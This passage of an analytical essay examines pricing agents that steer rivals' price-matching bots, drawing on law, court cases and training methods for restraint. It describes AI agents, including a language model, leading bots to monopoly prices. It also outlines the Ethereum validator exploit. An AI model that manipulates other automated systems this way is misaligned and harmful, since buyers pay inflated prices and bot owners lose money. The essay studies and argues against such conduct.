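### Newer laws on pricing algorithms

California's AB 325, in force since January 1, 2026, is the broadest recent state law on the subject. It applies to "common" pricing algorithms, which Cleary Gottlieb's *California's Antitrust Law Amendments Kick In, Targeting Algorithmic Pricing* defines as those that have two or more users and use competitors' data to set prices or other terms. A repricing bot that follows other sellers' prices and has thousands of subscribers could easily meet that definition. A tool like Nessie, which led prices and which only Amazon used, would not, so the law may not cover it.

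Using a common algorithm is not illegal in itself. According to the law firm Pillsbury, AB 325 prohibits using or distributing one as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and coercing another firm into adopting the price the algorithm recommends. The kettle shops did neither. The fast firm in Brown and MacKay's model coerces its rival in the everyday sense, but it uses its own program to change its own price, so the ban probably wouldn't apply.

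AB 325 also makes lawsuits easier to start. According to the California Legislature's analysis, a complaint must make an agreement plausible but need not include facts that tend to rule out independent action. That could help buyers who suspect a hidden agreement, but not those who know there wasn't one. The law may not extend much beyond what California already prohibited, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq. Other states have mostly focused on rents, and Adams James, Ohana and Ziser Smith give New York as an example in *AB 325 and SB 763*.

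A bill that Senator Amy Klobuchar introduced in Congress in 2024 would make firms disclose their pricing algorithms. It would also presume that competitors have agreed to fix prices if they share private data through a pricing algorithm. Bots that match competitors' prices need only public prices, so they could operate without triggering that presumption.

European law has a similar gap. In *Eturas* (2016), travel agencies shared a booking system with a built-in restriction. The EU's Court of Justice held that the restriction alone did not show that an agency had colluded if the agency was unaware of the message about it. The case against the owner of a matching bot is even weaker, because there is no message. The EU's separate rules on dominant firms might apply to a seller of Amazon's size, but not to a kettle shop.

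### A duty of care for the bot's owner

Schwartz argues that the law should focus on the bot being led instead of the agent leading it. The case of two Amazon booksellers whose bots each charged a multiple of the other's price shows why. Both bots updated once a day, so the prices rose tenfold about every ten days. By Schwartz's estimate, they passed $1,000 around March 8, 2011 and $10,000 around March 18. Nobody intervened until April, when the book cost millions of dollars and one seller cut its price to about $106.

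Neither seller intended this, and any two rules will do the same if their multipliers have a product above 1. A person matching prices by hand would have stopped long before the price reached a thousand dollars. Schwartz's case for a duty of care rests on that difference. A firm that replaces a person with a bot removes a check on prices, so it should answer for the foreseeable harm.

Under the proposal, a firm that bases its prices on competitors' prices would have to ensure that its program was not unreasonably prone to follow them above the competitive level. The program would pass if it checked for *deadweight loss*, the value of the purchases that buyers give up because the price is too high. In practice, this means checking whether it could earn more by charging less. Congress would probably have to amend the FTC Act to create this duty. The FTC could then enforce it against the marketplaces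 and software companies that supply most bots, instead of pursuing thousands of small shops.

#### Why not regulate the steering agent?

Schwartz gives several reasons not to restrict or penalise the leading program. It uses public information to make sensible business decisions, which is what Turner wanted to protect. Hiding rivals' prices from it would remove much of the benefit of automated pricing and might not work, since the program could still learn from its own profits that higher prices are more profitable. Penalising it for influencing rivals would also punish firms that raised a price just to test what customers would pay.

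Schwartz also argues, less convincingly, that the leading program never sacrifices short-term profit, which would make its conduct look like ordinary competition. The program avoids that sacrifice only if the bot reacts immediately. The map seller that raised its price from $4 to $6 earned $8 a day less until the bot caught up, and would not have accepted that loss if it had expected the bot to stay at $4. Nessie allegedly took the same risk many times. Investigators could look for such losses in a seller's records, although they would still have to distinguish them from honest price experiments.

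#### Three objections, and a fourth

The first objection is that firms might give up useful bots to avoid being sued. Schwartz replies that marketplaces supply most of the simple bots and would improve them rather than withdraw them, because marketplaces earn fees on sales. But a marketplace that takes a tenth of each sale would collect $7.20 a day from the map sellers at the monopoly price of $6, and only $6.40 at the competitive price. It would have no financial reason to fix the bots unless the law made it pay for the harm.

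The change would also be large. Schwartz acknowledges that nearly all the programs now available from Amazon, Walmart and the vendor Repricer would fail a strict version of the test. Musolff found that repricing tools lowered prices when sellers first adopted them, so removing a marketplace's bots could leave some buyers worse off.

A second worry is that small sellers would turn to a few suppliers of advanced software, whose similar programs might learn to collude. Schwartz answers that the market is already concentrated and that the danger is speculative. He also expects even slightly smarter programs to make collusion much less likely. The simulations by Wang and colleagues support only a weaker version of this claim, since replacing an undercutting bot with a second learner recovered about a quarter of what buyers had lost. Some other learning algorithms lower prices when paired with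 each other, so the duty's benefit would depend on which programs replaced the bots.

Critics might also say that nobody can draw a clear line between gullible and careful programs. Schwartz would begin with the clearest cases, bots that never check whether they would earn more at a lower price. In the map example, this check works well against a seller that leads by raising its price. If the bot picks its most profitable price instead of copying the leader, the leader can raise the bot's price only to $4.07.

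The gullibility test is less effective against other kinds of steering. The slow map site can try one price after another against Brown and MacKay's percentage rule and correctly find that price cuts don't raise its profit. The no-regret learner that Arunachaleswaran and colleagues studied also compares prices carefully. Both would pass the test because they check their options, even though another seller has arranged the results of those checks.

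Finally, an advanced program might learn to behave like a gullible one because being led is profitable. Schwartz considered this technically out of reach in January 2026. By October, Tran and Yu had trained small language models that became matching bots, though the models learned to copy because copying brought an immediate gain, not to attract a leader. An owner who wants to be led can also skip the learning and pick a matching rule from a menu. The duty of care would at least cover that owner, since it applies regardless of intent.

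### What it costs to make a bot harder to lead

Owners could make most bots harder to steer by changing a few settings. The table compares some options for the second map site, assuming the first site knows the bot's rule and sets its own price accordingly.

| The bot's rule | Prices | Bot owner's daily profit | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match any price | $6 each | $36 | $36 |
| Match up to $5 | $5 each | $35 | $49 |
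| Match up to $4.50 | $4.50 each | $33.75 | $56.25 |
| Choose the most profitable price | Leader $4.29, bot $4.07 | $33.15 | $61.21 |
| Never go above $4 | $4 each | $32 | $64 |

Every change costs the owner money, so owners are unlikely to make them voluntarily. But a ceiling of $5 costs the owner only $1 a day and saves buyers $13, because a small cut from the monopoly price barely reduces profit, while buyers gain from every cent of it. A mild rule for all bots could therefore remove much of the harm without costing sellers much.

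#### Ceilings tied to cost

A fixed price ceiling soon goes out of date. The coffee carts from the first section have costs of $1 a cup, and their competitive price is $3. Suppose one cart uses a matching bot with a ceiling of cost plus $2.20. A leader can raise both prices only to $3.20, and the bot's owner makes $83.60 a day instead of the $90 it would make at $4. If more expensive beans add 50 cents to the cost of each cup, the competitive price rises to $3.33 and the ceiling rises to $3.70, whereas a ceiling fixed at $3.20 would have kept the cart below the competitive price.

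The owner still has to choose a reasonable margin. A large one gives a leader room to raise prices, but a small one stops the cart from charging more when demand jumps, so it may sell out.

#### Ignoring sudden increases

A bot could refuse to follow any price increase of more than 5 per cent. The leading map site would then raise its price from $4 to $6 in nine smaller steps, which takes a little over two hours if the bot updates every 15 minutes. A limit of 1 per cent a day works better because it stretches the same increase over about six weeks, but it only delays the harm. It also leaves the bot's owner selling too cheaply after a genuine rise in costs, unless the bot makes an exception when its own supplier charges more.

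A bot that followed rivals' price cuts but never their increases could not be led to raise its price. But it would stay at a rival's sale price after the sale ended, which is the problem Amazon says Nessie was meant to solve. The owner would need another way to raise the price again, such as a target margin.

#### Slower or less predictable responses

If the bot waited a week before matching, the leading map site would lose $56 before its rival followed, then make it back in the next two weeks. The delay might deter a seller whose market changes quickly, but not a patient one. Meanwhile, the bot's owner would lose sales whenever a rival cut its price, especially if the products were nearly identical. Having the bot follow only some increases doesn't help much, since Amazon allegedly considered Nessie worthwhile if rivals followed one increase in five.

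Randomness is more useful if the bot occasionally tries a lower price and records the result. With both map sites at $6, a bot that tried $4.50 would earn at a rate of $40.50 a day instead of $36, and would learn that the high price was a mistake. This is a simple version of the check that Schwartz wants. The check fails if the leader matches the trial price immediately, because each site then earns $33.75 a day and the cut looks like a bad idea.

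#### Rewarding the seller that cuts first

A marketplace could change these incentives without changing anyone's bot. For example, it could publish price increases at once but make a seller wait a day before matching a rival's cut. With the bot at a $6 ceiling, the leading map site could cut its price to $4.50 and make $40.50 that day, more than the $36 it makes by staying at $6. Once the bot had matched the cut, the leader could bring the bot's price back up to $6 within minutes and cut again.

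The bot's owner would make about $27 a day, less than the $32 it would make under ordinary competition, and would finally have a reason to replace the bot. Consumer surplus would rise from $36 to about $47. But honest sellers would have to wait too, and their customers would pay the old price for another day. Without the ceiling, the leader could also push the bot to an absurd price and leave it there for the day.

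The FTC alleges that Amazon's rules penalise low prices on other sites. Rhodes reports that, according to the agency, Amazon has since 2015 disqualified a seller's offer from the main purchase button when it finds a lower price elsewhere. The FTC and the states suing with it say the pricing rules cost American consumers more than $11 billion a year. Amazon says the rules are about customer trust.

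## The arguments for and against restraint

The first kettle shop may legally steer its rival's bot, but that doesn't settle whether the shop's agent should do it. There are four serious answers: nobody does wrong, the steering agent does, the bot's owner does, or it depends on whether outsiders lose or gain. Two court cases help test these answers, because in both the bots' owners lost money instead of sharing the profit.

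### Anticipating rivals is part of competing

One argument against restraint is that using a bot's predictable rules is ordinary competition. A shop that knows its rival always holds a sale in January will plan for the sale, and nobody thinks it owes the rival a warning. On this view, a bot is just a more predictable rival. Its owner chose the rule, often from a short menu, and can change it in minutes. An agent that ignored what it knew about the rule would do its job badly to protect a competitor from that competitor's own decision.

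Three of the five judges in a Norwegian Supreme Court case, *HR-2012-00919-A* (Norges Høyesterett, 2012), accepted much of this reasoning. Two day traders who didn't know each other had noticed and used the same weakness in a share-trading robot run by the broker Timber Hill. The robot offered all day to buy certain shares at one price and sell them at a slightly higher one. After each trade it moved both prices, however few shares had changed hands.

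The following prices, in kroner, are invented, but the pattern is the one the traders used.

| Trader's action | Price per share | Robot then buys at | Robot then sells at |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 100.00 | 100.50 |
| Buys 1,000 shares | 100.50 | 100.50 | 101.00 |
| Buys 10 | 101.00 | 101.00 | 101.50 |
| Buys 10 | 101.50 | 101.50 | 102.00 |
| Buys 10 | 102.00 | 102.00 | 102.50 |
| Buys 10 | 102.50 | 102.50 | 103.00 |
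| Sells 1,000 | 102.50 | 102.00 | 102.50 |
| Sells 40 | 102.00 | 101.50 | 102.00 |

The trader pays 104,570 kroner and gets back 106,580, a profit of 2,010 before fees. Without the four small purchases, the trader would have sold the thousand shares for what they cost. The method worked only in shares that few other people were trading, and the trader had to finish within minutes. Prosecutors charged one trader with 42 such rounds and the other with 30. Together the two made about 400,000 kroner before fees.

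All five judges agreed that the trades fell within the wording of Norway's ban on market manipulation. The traders' small purchases made the price rise, whereas an ordinary speculator buys hoping that it will. The majority still acquitted the traders, though Judge Webster, who wrote the leading opinion, expressed some doubt. The Supreme Court of Norway (2012) explains in its English summary that the traders had in effect reacted to an inefficiency in the market. They had traded openly and given no false information, and expert witnesses testified that the market accepted such methods.

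Webster also pointed out that a firm can sensibly choose a cheap program knowing that some opponents will profit from its flaws, because a better one might cost more than the losses. Webster was reluctant to threaten other investors with punishment for adapting to a program whose owner had accepted those losses.

Judge Tønder, dissenting, thought the comparison with a careless human competitor failed because a person who traded as the robot did would soon notice the losses and stop. The robot could not detect them, so the traders continued for months. Tønder also rejected their claim to have done the market a service by exposing the flaw, since they could have reported it to the financial regulator instead of exploiting it dozens of times.

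Timber Hill eventually stopped its robot from moving prices in this way. The owner of a matching bot has no such reason to act, because the owner profits from being led. Buyers are in a worse position because they did not choose the rule and cannot change it. An owner's acceptance of a risk can excuse only harm to that owner.

The majority's reasoning depends on this point too. Webster gave weight to the traders' small scale and to the experts' view that other investors had not received a misleading signal. Knudsen (2012), the prosecutor in the case, asks in the presentation *Robotsaken* whether traders are now free to manipulate a market when their opponent is a robot. The judgment doesn't go that far. A larger trader whose purchases misled other investors would have had a much weaker defence.

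### Harm done through a predictable instrument

If a man tells a small child to carry a coat out of a shop, he has stolen the coat even though he never touched it. Lawyers call the child an *innocent agent*. Under the Model Penal Code, an influential template for American criminal law, a person with the state of mind the offence requires is accountable if "he causes an innocent or irresponsible person to engage in such conduct" (Open Casebook, *Accomplice Liability*). Williams (1992) points out in *Innocent Agency and Causation* that the person who uses an innocent agent is not an accessory, because the agent has committed no crime to be an accessory to.

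The innocent agent can be a competent adult. In the 1985 Virginia case *Bailey v. Commonwealth*, Joseph Bailey goaded a drunken neighbour over the radio into waiting outside with a gun, then sent the police there. The neighbour fired at the officers, who shot back, as police under fire predictably do, and killed him. Bailey argued that he had been at home two miles away and had no control over anyone at the scene. The court still held him responsible because he had acted through people who did not know he was using them.

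However, another person's free decision usually does affect responsibility. According to a University of Chicago dissertation by Capps, the legal scholar Sanford Kadish described a general limit in the common law, under which responsibility for a crime normally doesn't extend back through someone else's voluntary act. If a human manager at the second kettle shop sees the $36 price and decides to match it, that decision comes between the first shop and the buyers. A matching bot makes no such decision. Its owner did choose the rule, but made that choice before the price increase.

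A firm that replaces its manager with a bot may therefore shift some responsibility for the price onto whoever leads the bot. This seems reasonable, since the leader now controls the result much more closely. It also weakens an argument from the Norwegian case. *Norwegian traders convicted for outsmarting US stock broker algorithm* reports that, after a lower court convicted the traders, one of their lawyers said that having an idea of how the computer would change its prices did not make them responsible for what it did. This argument would be stronger if the traders had been predicting a person.

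The innocent-agent doctrine applies in Australian law only if the prosecution proves that the defendant procured another's conduct "as their agent", as the Attorney-General's Department's *11.3 Innocent agency* explains. A shop that raises its price because its costs have gone up has not procured a bot's price rise, even if it expects the bot to follow. It comes closer to procuring that rise if it raises its own price only to get the bot to follow.

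More importantly, the doctrine can only transfer blame from one party to another. Taking a coat is theft whoever does it, but a single owner of both kettle shops could normally charge $36 in each without breaking the law. Someone who defends steering can therefore accept the whole doctrine and still deny that there was any wrong for the bot to pass on. To answer this, a critic must explain why profiting from the higher price is wrong.

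### Heath's argument from market failure

In most of life, people have to weigh other people's interests against their own, but society lets firms pursue profit with much less regard for anyone else. The philosopher Joseph Heath argues that this is because competition normally leads to good results. A coffee cart owner who wants more profit has to sell better coffee or charge less for it, which benefits commuters.

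The same explanation limits what firms may do. If competition makes profit-seeking acceptable, it can't justify profits a firm makes because competition has broken down. Heath (2014), in *Morality, Competition, and the Firm*, argues that profiting from market failures is wrong because "it undermines the social benefits that justify the profit orientation". His examples of such failures include pollution that harms other people and buyers' ignorance of what they are buying. The argument doesn't depend on any duty of loyalty to customers.

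Leading a matching bot fits this description. The map site that raises its price from $4 to $6 earns more without improving its maps or cutting its costs, because the bot has removed the cheaper alternative that would normally hold the price down. Buyers lose more than the two sellers gain. The agent's duty to the site's owner doesn't excuse this either. If the owner has no right to pursue profit this way, the owner can't give an agent a duty to do it.

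Steinberg (2017), in *The Inapplicability of the Market-Failures Approach in a Non-Ideal World*, doubts that Heath's argument works in real markets, because it derives moral constraints from perfectly competitive markets, which hardly exist. When a market has several failures, correcting one can make the result worse. If kettle factories cause pollution that nobody pays for, an agent that pushes up the price of kettles also reduces the pollution. An agent therefore can't assume that every price above the competitive level does harm overall. This gives the agent a reason to look for a second failure, but not to assume that one always exists and cancels the first.

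Another problem is that an outcome can be efficient but unfair to buyers. When Bichler and colleagues' language model led a simple bot up to the highest price that buyers would pay, the buyers lost their entire surplus, but all of them still bought the product. Economists would call that outcome as efficient as the competitive one, because the sellers gained exactly what the buyers lost.

On a strict reading, then, Heath's argument doesn't count against the case in which buyers lost the most. Heath could reply that firms can't check the efficiency of every sale and should follow general rules, such as competing only through price and quality. Leading the bot would break that rule. It seems simpler to treat the buyers' loss as a separate reason for restraint, and to use Heath's argument only to explain why "we were only seeking profit" doesn't outweigh that loss.

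### The bot's owner chose the rule

Schwartz's proposed duty of care puts the burden on the bot's owner, who can often prevent the harm most easily. The owner can set a price ceiling in a minute, and it protects buyers from every seller who might lead the bot, while a restrained agent protects them only from itself. If the duty fell on leaders instead, every seller in the market would have to study its rivals' software before changing a price.

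The owner also chose to copy a rival's price, which lets the rival set what the owner charges, and the owner keeps the profit when the price goes up. It is hard to regard such an owner as a bystander, even if the bot is as innocent as the child with the coat.

But one person's carelessness doesn't cancel another's responsibility. If a landlord leaves the street door unlocked and a burglar walks in, the landlord has let the tenants down, but the burglar is still responsible for the burglary. Similarly, the owner of a price-matching bot may have a duty to buyers to cap the bot's prices, while the agent steering the bot has a duty to them not to exploit its pricing rule.

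The steering agent may also know far more about the harm than the other agent's owner does. A small seller who switches on a marketplace's free tool might never think about price increases, while the steering agent has used the bot's responses to calculate the most profitable price. Even a careful owner can miss the problem. In Brown and MacKay's model, the slow seller tested its prices and still ended up charging what the fast firm wanted.

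Telling the owner is an obvious middle course, but it is risky between competitors, because a message such as "your bot follows my price increases" could look like an invitation to fix prices. Tønder's suggestion of going to the regulator would be safer, although a regulator could do little about a bot that isn't breaking any regulations.

### When outsiders gain

If steering is wrong because of what it does to third parties, it should be acceptable when they benefit. The courier's agent exploits the warehouse's rule when it books a quiet loading slot, and recipients get their parcels sooner. An agent could also get a rival's bot to lower its price, which would help buyers. In such cases, banning agents from using what they know about other agents' rules would make third parties worse off.

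The cases are harder when a bot owner's loss might benefit outsiders. On Ethereum, a network for trading cryptocurrencies, *sandwich bots* look for other people's pending orders. If someone is about to buy a token, the bot buys it first, which raises the price that person pays, then sells at a profit right after their purchase.

*The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal* (Chowdhary, 2026) describes how the brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno used this habit against the bots in April 2023. They placed eight orders as bait, and the bots bought tokens to resell moments later. The brothers also ran a *validator*, one of the computers that add blocks of trades to the network's record.

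A validator normally has to commit to a block before seeing the trades inside it. The brothers' validator signed a commitment with two important fields set to zero. The software that passed blocks to validators didn't check those fields and revealed the contents anyway. The brothers then swapped in their own trades before the bots could resell. In one example from the trial, a bot had paid $2.3 million for tokens worth $8.25. According to prosecutors, the brothers took about $25 million in 12 seconds.

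A jury failed to agree on a verdict in November 2025. On November 16, 2026, Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted the brothers of wire fraud and two related conspiracy charges, and ordered the case closed with no retrial. Wire fraud requires a false statement that matters, and Clarke found that the false fields "had no effect on the behavior of [their] recipient". She described the network as "a trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use".

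*Code is Law* (Toon, 2026) quotes Peter Van Valkenburgh of Coin Center, a cryptocurrency policy group, who had worried that the prosecution's theory would let the government "impose its own code of conduct on Ethereum validators". This is another form of the argument against a special duty, since it holds that people who enter a market without rules shouldn't discover afterwards that there was a rule. But Clarke did not decide whether the brothers had behaved well. According to the ruling, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*, the question was not whether their conduct was "right or moral".

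Someone who cares only about third parties might approve of the scheme, since the bots made their money from ordinary traders. But the brothers kept the $25 million, and those traders would have benefited only if the bots had become more cautious afterwards. In a similar case in Norway, AmCham Norway's *Norwegian Day Traders Cleared of Wrongdoing*, which reproduces a Financial Times report, describes how local traders came to see the two men as Robin Hood figures, although they had only taken money from an unpopular kind of firm and had not given it to the poor.

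In the brothers' scheme, placing bait for a bot that reacts in a known way is steering, but obtaining a sealed block through a software flaw is closer to breaking in. That would be excusable only if outsiders gained a great deal. The bait is also a problem if the brothers never meant to complete the orders, because it then resembles a shop's listing for a kettle it doesn't have. Clarke found no misrepresentation in these trades that could support a fraud charge, but a person can mislead others without committing fraud.

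Buyers' gains can also be temporary. Suppose an agent leads a rival's bot to price below cost until the rival closes. Buyers pay less for a few months, but then have only one shop to choose from. An agent that considers only current prices would mistake this for helping buyers.

### What restraint costs, and whether it achieves anything

In pricing, a seller that refuses to lead a bot can earn more than one that leads it. The third site that entered the map market and set its own price makes $34.84 a day, while the site leading the bot makes $33.07. A firm's worry that its own restraint would only help a less scrupulous rival is therefore partly mistaken in pricing.

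With only two sites, restraint costs the first map site $4 of the $36 it could make each day, although no rival can take over its role and collect the money. Restraint costs more in negotiation. A supplier that settles early with the hospital's script instead of waiting for its top price gives up $1 million a year, money that a competitor that waits can use to expand.

Whether the sacrifice helps anyone depends on what others in the market do. *What's the Point of Efficiency?*, a critique of Heath, argues that the duty not to exploit market failures has to bind everyone who takes part in the market, because even if all managers complied, the market would not tend towards efficiency if everyone else exploited those failures. In the map market with two sites, one restrained agent saves buyers the full $28 a day, but in a market with ten capable sellers, another may soon take the lead.

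That is a good argument for common rules, but a weaker one for steering other agents until those rules exist. It is weaker still for the developer of a widely used agent, because a single shop's restraint affects one market, but if thousands of firms set prices with the same model, its developer's decision affects all of them.

Ordinary price leadership looks the same from outside. When one petrol station raises its price and the station opposite follows, an observer can't tell whether the first had higher costs or hoped the other would follow. Webster gave a similar example from share trading. A respected investor buys into a company, others copy the purchase, the price goes up, and the investor sells, as planned from the start. Webster wrote that opinions may differ on the ethics, but nobody would prosecute if the investor did nothing else to mislead people.

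This is a serious problem for a court, which has to infer reasons from prices. It is less serious for the agent, which can use its own estimate of demand to work out what it would charge if the rival's price didn't change. A moral rule can therefore make finer distinctions than a law can. Its defenders would still have to explain why leading a bot on price is worse than leading a petrol station's owner. The best explanation is probably that the owner can decide not to follow, though there may be little difference if the owner always follows out of habit.

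**The agent may not know whom it harms.** In online retail this is usually clear, since buyers lose when prices rise. It is much less clear when a supplier bargains with a hospital, which may pass the extra cost on. The Norwegian traders may not have known that they affected anyone besides Timber Hill. But according to the dissent in Norges Høyesterett, the head of derivatives at the bank DnB NOR Markets contacted the exchange several times because swings in one of the shares had been moving the prices of the bank's derivatives.

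Ignorance is a weaker excuse when the agent could easily have found out. An agent that has run enough trials to learn a bot's rule could at least check whether other buyers are paying more, without identifying them individually. It might need to ask a person about effects that never appear in a price, such as lorries outside bedrooms at three in the morning.

### A candidate test

The arguments so far suggest two questions for an agent that is about to act on what it knows of a rule-follower:

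1. Would the action still be worth taking if the rule-follower did not respond?
2. If not, does the response leave third parties worse off?

If the answer to the first question is yes, the agent is competing in the ordinary way and can go ahead. If the answer is no, the agent is steering, and it should hold back when the answer to the second question is yes. "Worth taking" means the action would be the agent's best choice, not merely better than doing nothing.

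The table applies the test to four cases. In the first, a map site starts paying its mapmaker $1 for every download. In the last, two map sites that match prices still charge $3 after a rival's weekend sale, below the competitive price of $4.

| Action | Worth taking without a response? | Third parties worse off because of the response? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The site with the new $1 cost raises its price from $4 to $4.50, and a bot copies it | Yes | Yes | Go ahead |
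| A map site raises its price from $4 to $6 to lead a bot | No | Yes | Hold back |
| A courier's agent books a quiet slot because the warehouse rewards early booking | No | No | Go ahead |
| After the sale, one map site jumps from $3 to $4 so that the other will follow | No | Yes | Hold back |

The first two cases show why the test needs its first question. Buyers pay more in both, but a site whose costs have risen would charge $4.50 even if its rival stayed at $4. Without that question, an agent would never be allowed to raise its price to cover higher costs if a rival's bot matched its prices. The second question is needed for cases like the courier's, where the agent is plainly steering the warehouse's program but nobody has reason to mind.

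The last result is awkward because the test forbids a jump to $4, the price buyers would pay under ordinary competition. The jump counts as steering because the best price would be $3.75 if the other site stayed at $3, and it costs buyers $17 a day in consumer surplus. To pass the test, the agent would have to leave both sites stuck at the sale price, which is the problem Amazon says it built Nessie to solve.

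One fix is to compare buyers' position with the competitive outcome instead of with today's price. The agent could then charge up to $4. But real sellers rarely know the competitive price, and an agent with a profit target might estimate it too high.

A better fix is to let the agent raise its price in steps, each of which passes the first question. It first moves to $3.75, its best price while the other site charges $3. Once the bot has matched that, the agent's best price is about $3.94, then $3.98, and so on. The steps shrink to nothing at $4, so the agent ends up at the competitive price without needing to know it in advance. Oddly, the test still gives different answers for one jump and several steps to the same price. But the steps stop by themselves, while an agent that allows itself a jump has to decide how far to go.

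If an action counted as "worth taking" whenever it beat doing nothing, the site could jump from $3 to almost $4.50, because it would earn slightly more there than at $3 even if its rival didn't change its price. The bot would then follow it to a price above the competitive level.

The test also leaves out the rule-follower's owner. The Norwegian traders' small purchases fail the first question, since they made sense only because the robot would react. The answer to the second depends on whether DnB and other investors lost anything, which is close to the issue that divided the judges. The Peraire-Buenos' bait might well pass, assuming ordinary traders were no worse off, although it helped cost the bots' owners $25 million. An agent would therefore need the usual rules against deception and breaking into systems as well as the test.

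## Training an agent to hold back

If developers train a pricing agent only on profit, it will lead a matching bot to $6, because it earns more at $6 than at $4. To prevent this, they can change what the training rewards, which rivals the agent practises against, what it sees, or what they teach it about harming buyers.

The evidence on whether any of this works is indirect. Tran and Yu trained language models against pricing bots, but to study how agents learn to collude. The other relevant experiments involve simple games, article recommendations and AI assistants in fictional ethical dilemmas. None of these researchers trained an agent specifically not to steer rule-followers, so the figures for the map sellers are calculations rather than experimental results.

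### Adding buyers' losses to the reward

The most direct change is to reward the agent for what buyers keep as well as for profit. The developer multiplies consumer surplus by a weight, λ, and adds it to the agent's own profit. When the second map site's bot matches every price, each site sells 12 − *p* maps, and the reward is

*p*(12 − *p*) + λ(12 − *p*)²

The agent's best price is then

*p* = (6 − 12λ)/(1 − λ)

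| Weight on buyers (λ) | Price at both sites | Each site's daily profit | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $6.00 | $36.00 | $36.00 |
| 0.1 | $5.33 | $35.56 | $44.44 |
| 0.25 | $4.00 | $32.00 | $64.00 |
| 0.4 | $2.00 | $20.00 | $100.00 |
| 0.5 | $0.00 | $0.00 | $144.00 |

With a weight of just 0.1 on buyers' gains, the agent's owner gives up 44 cents a day and buyers gain $8.44. At 0.25, the agent charges the competitive price. At 0.5, it gives the maps away, because a download costs nothing to supply and a dollar for buyers then counts as much as a dollar for sellers. The two count equally at a weight of a half because the reward includes only one of the two sites' equal profits.

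A weight of 0.25 is right only for this market. If one map site raises its price by $1 and its rival doesn't follow, it loses two customers a day, one of them to the rival. If a bot matches the increase, the site keeps the customer it would have lost to the rival, and the weight has to offset that advantage. For two similar sellers with this kind of demand, the weight that restores the competitive price is half the share of lost customers who would have gone to the rival. Here that share is 0.5, so the weight is 0.25.

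If the maps were nearly identical, the site would lose 21 customers, 20 of them to its rival, and the right weight would be about 0.48. An agent with a weight of 0.25 would still charge $4 in that market, more than seven times the competitive price of 55 cents. A developer whose agent runs in thousands of shops would have to set a separate weight for each product or accept that the weight will often be wrong.

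The developer also has to estimate consumer surplus, because sales records show what people paid but not the most they would have paid. The site has no records of people who bought from its rival or bought nothing. If the reward counted only the site's own customers, it would miss half the harm, and an agent with a weight of 0.25 would charge $5.14. Errors in the estimate also matter more once an agent trains on it, because the agent tends to find, by trial and error, the prices at which the estimate is too high.

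The weight costs the owner money even when there is no bot to lead. Against a rival that picks its own most profitable price, an agent with a weight of 0.25 charges $3.40 and the rival charges $3.85. Buyers are better off, but the agent's owner makes $30.76 a day instead of $32 and might well switch to a different agent.

A narrower penalty would cover only the loss buyers suffer because the rival bot responded. In the map market, charging the agent 50 cents for each dollar of that loss is just enough to keep its price at $4. If the rival doesn't respond, the penalty is zero. But the developer needs to know both how much buyers lost and what the rival would have charged if the agent hadn't changed its price.

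Researchers have often given agents a stake in other players' payoffs to encourage cooperation in games. In *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024) point out that such a stake restrains only the agent that has it and gives that agent no way to control a selfish one. With two map sites this hardly matters, because the bot follows the agent. If a third site without such a stake began leading the bot, the restrained agent could undercut them both but couldn't stop them.

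### Removing the gain from influencing the bot

A developer can also leave buyers out of the reward and train the agent as if its price had no effect on the bot's. If the bot charges *p*₂, the agent's best price is (12 + *p*₂)/4. Starting with both sites at $6, the agent cuts its price to $4.50. Each time the bot matches its price, the agent cuts again, to about $4.13 and then about $4.03, until both prices settle at $4. The developer doesn't need to know the competitive price or estimate consumer surplus.

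Training an agent to hold back means turning the first question of the candidate test, whether an action would be worth taking if the rule-follower did not respond, into a training objective. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) describes a general method, which uses a diagram with arrows running from an agent's action, through the things it affects, to its reward. The map agent's price affects its profit directly, through its own sales, and indirectly, through the bot's price. The agent therefore has a *control incentive* over the bot's price, which roughly means that it could earn a different amount if it could set that price separately. A *path-specific objective* leaves out the effects that pass through the bot.

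Farquhar and colleagues designed the method for things that are easy to manipulate on purpose but hard to write a good reward for. One of their examples is an asset's market price, which it may be illegal to influence deliberately.

The method also bears on whether an agent without a plan in words can intend to steer the bot. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) formally defines intention and proves that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if a path runs from its decision, through that outcome, to its reward. This definition applies to a Q-learner's table as much as to a language model's notes. An agent trained without the path through the bot may still move the bot's price, but only as a side effect.

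To remove the path, the training program calculates the reward using the price the bot would have charged if the agent had behaved in a default way. The developer can get this price by simulating a default policy, writing a rule for how the bot's price normally changes, or freezing the bot's price at its current value. Freezing it produces the steps from $6 down to $4.

Farquhar and colleagues consider a simulated default policy the most principled choice if the developer trusts the policy and can simulate it well. A bad default can keep prices too high. If the default is to keep charging $6, the simulated bot also stays at $6, so the agent stops at $4.50.

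#### What the experiments found

In Farquhar and colleagues' simplest experiment, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is blocking the short way, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in. An agent whose training freezes the person's position takes the long way, though it will use the short way if the person ends up in the river for another reason. Similarly, a map agent with this training wouldn't push a bot up to $6, but it would undercut a bot that was already at $6.

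The other experiment simulated programs that recommend articles to ten types of user, whose tastes shift towards whatever they are shown. An ordinary program gains by making users more predictable. Path-specific objectives reduced the change in users' tastes with no meaningful loss of accuracy, and added less than 15 per cent to the training time. Tastes still drifted, and even random recommendations changed them a little.

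Removing an incentive is therefore safe only if the system is unlikely to go wrong by accident, a condition that Farquhar and colleagues call *stability*. Pricing bots don't always meet it. The two Amazon booksellers' bots pushed a book's price past $23 million, although neither was trying to influence the other. Suppose a bot in the map market always charges 20 per cent more than the agent. An agent that treats the bot's price as fixed ends up charging $4.29, and the bot charges $5.14. Both prices are above the competitive level, but far below the $7.50 and $9 that result when the agent leads.

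A firm also usually can't measure effects along a single path by experimenting in its own shop when those effects build up over several rounds, because its sales figures include the bot's responses. It needs either a simulation in which it can replace the bot's price or further assumptions about how the market works.

#### Counting only immediate profit

A cruder way to remove the incentive is to reward the agent only for the current round's profit. This worked for Tran and Yu's short-sighted agents, whose rival copied them a round later.

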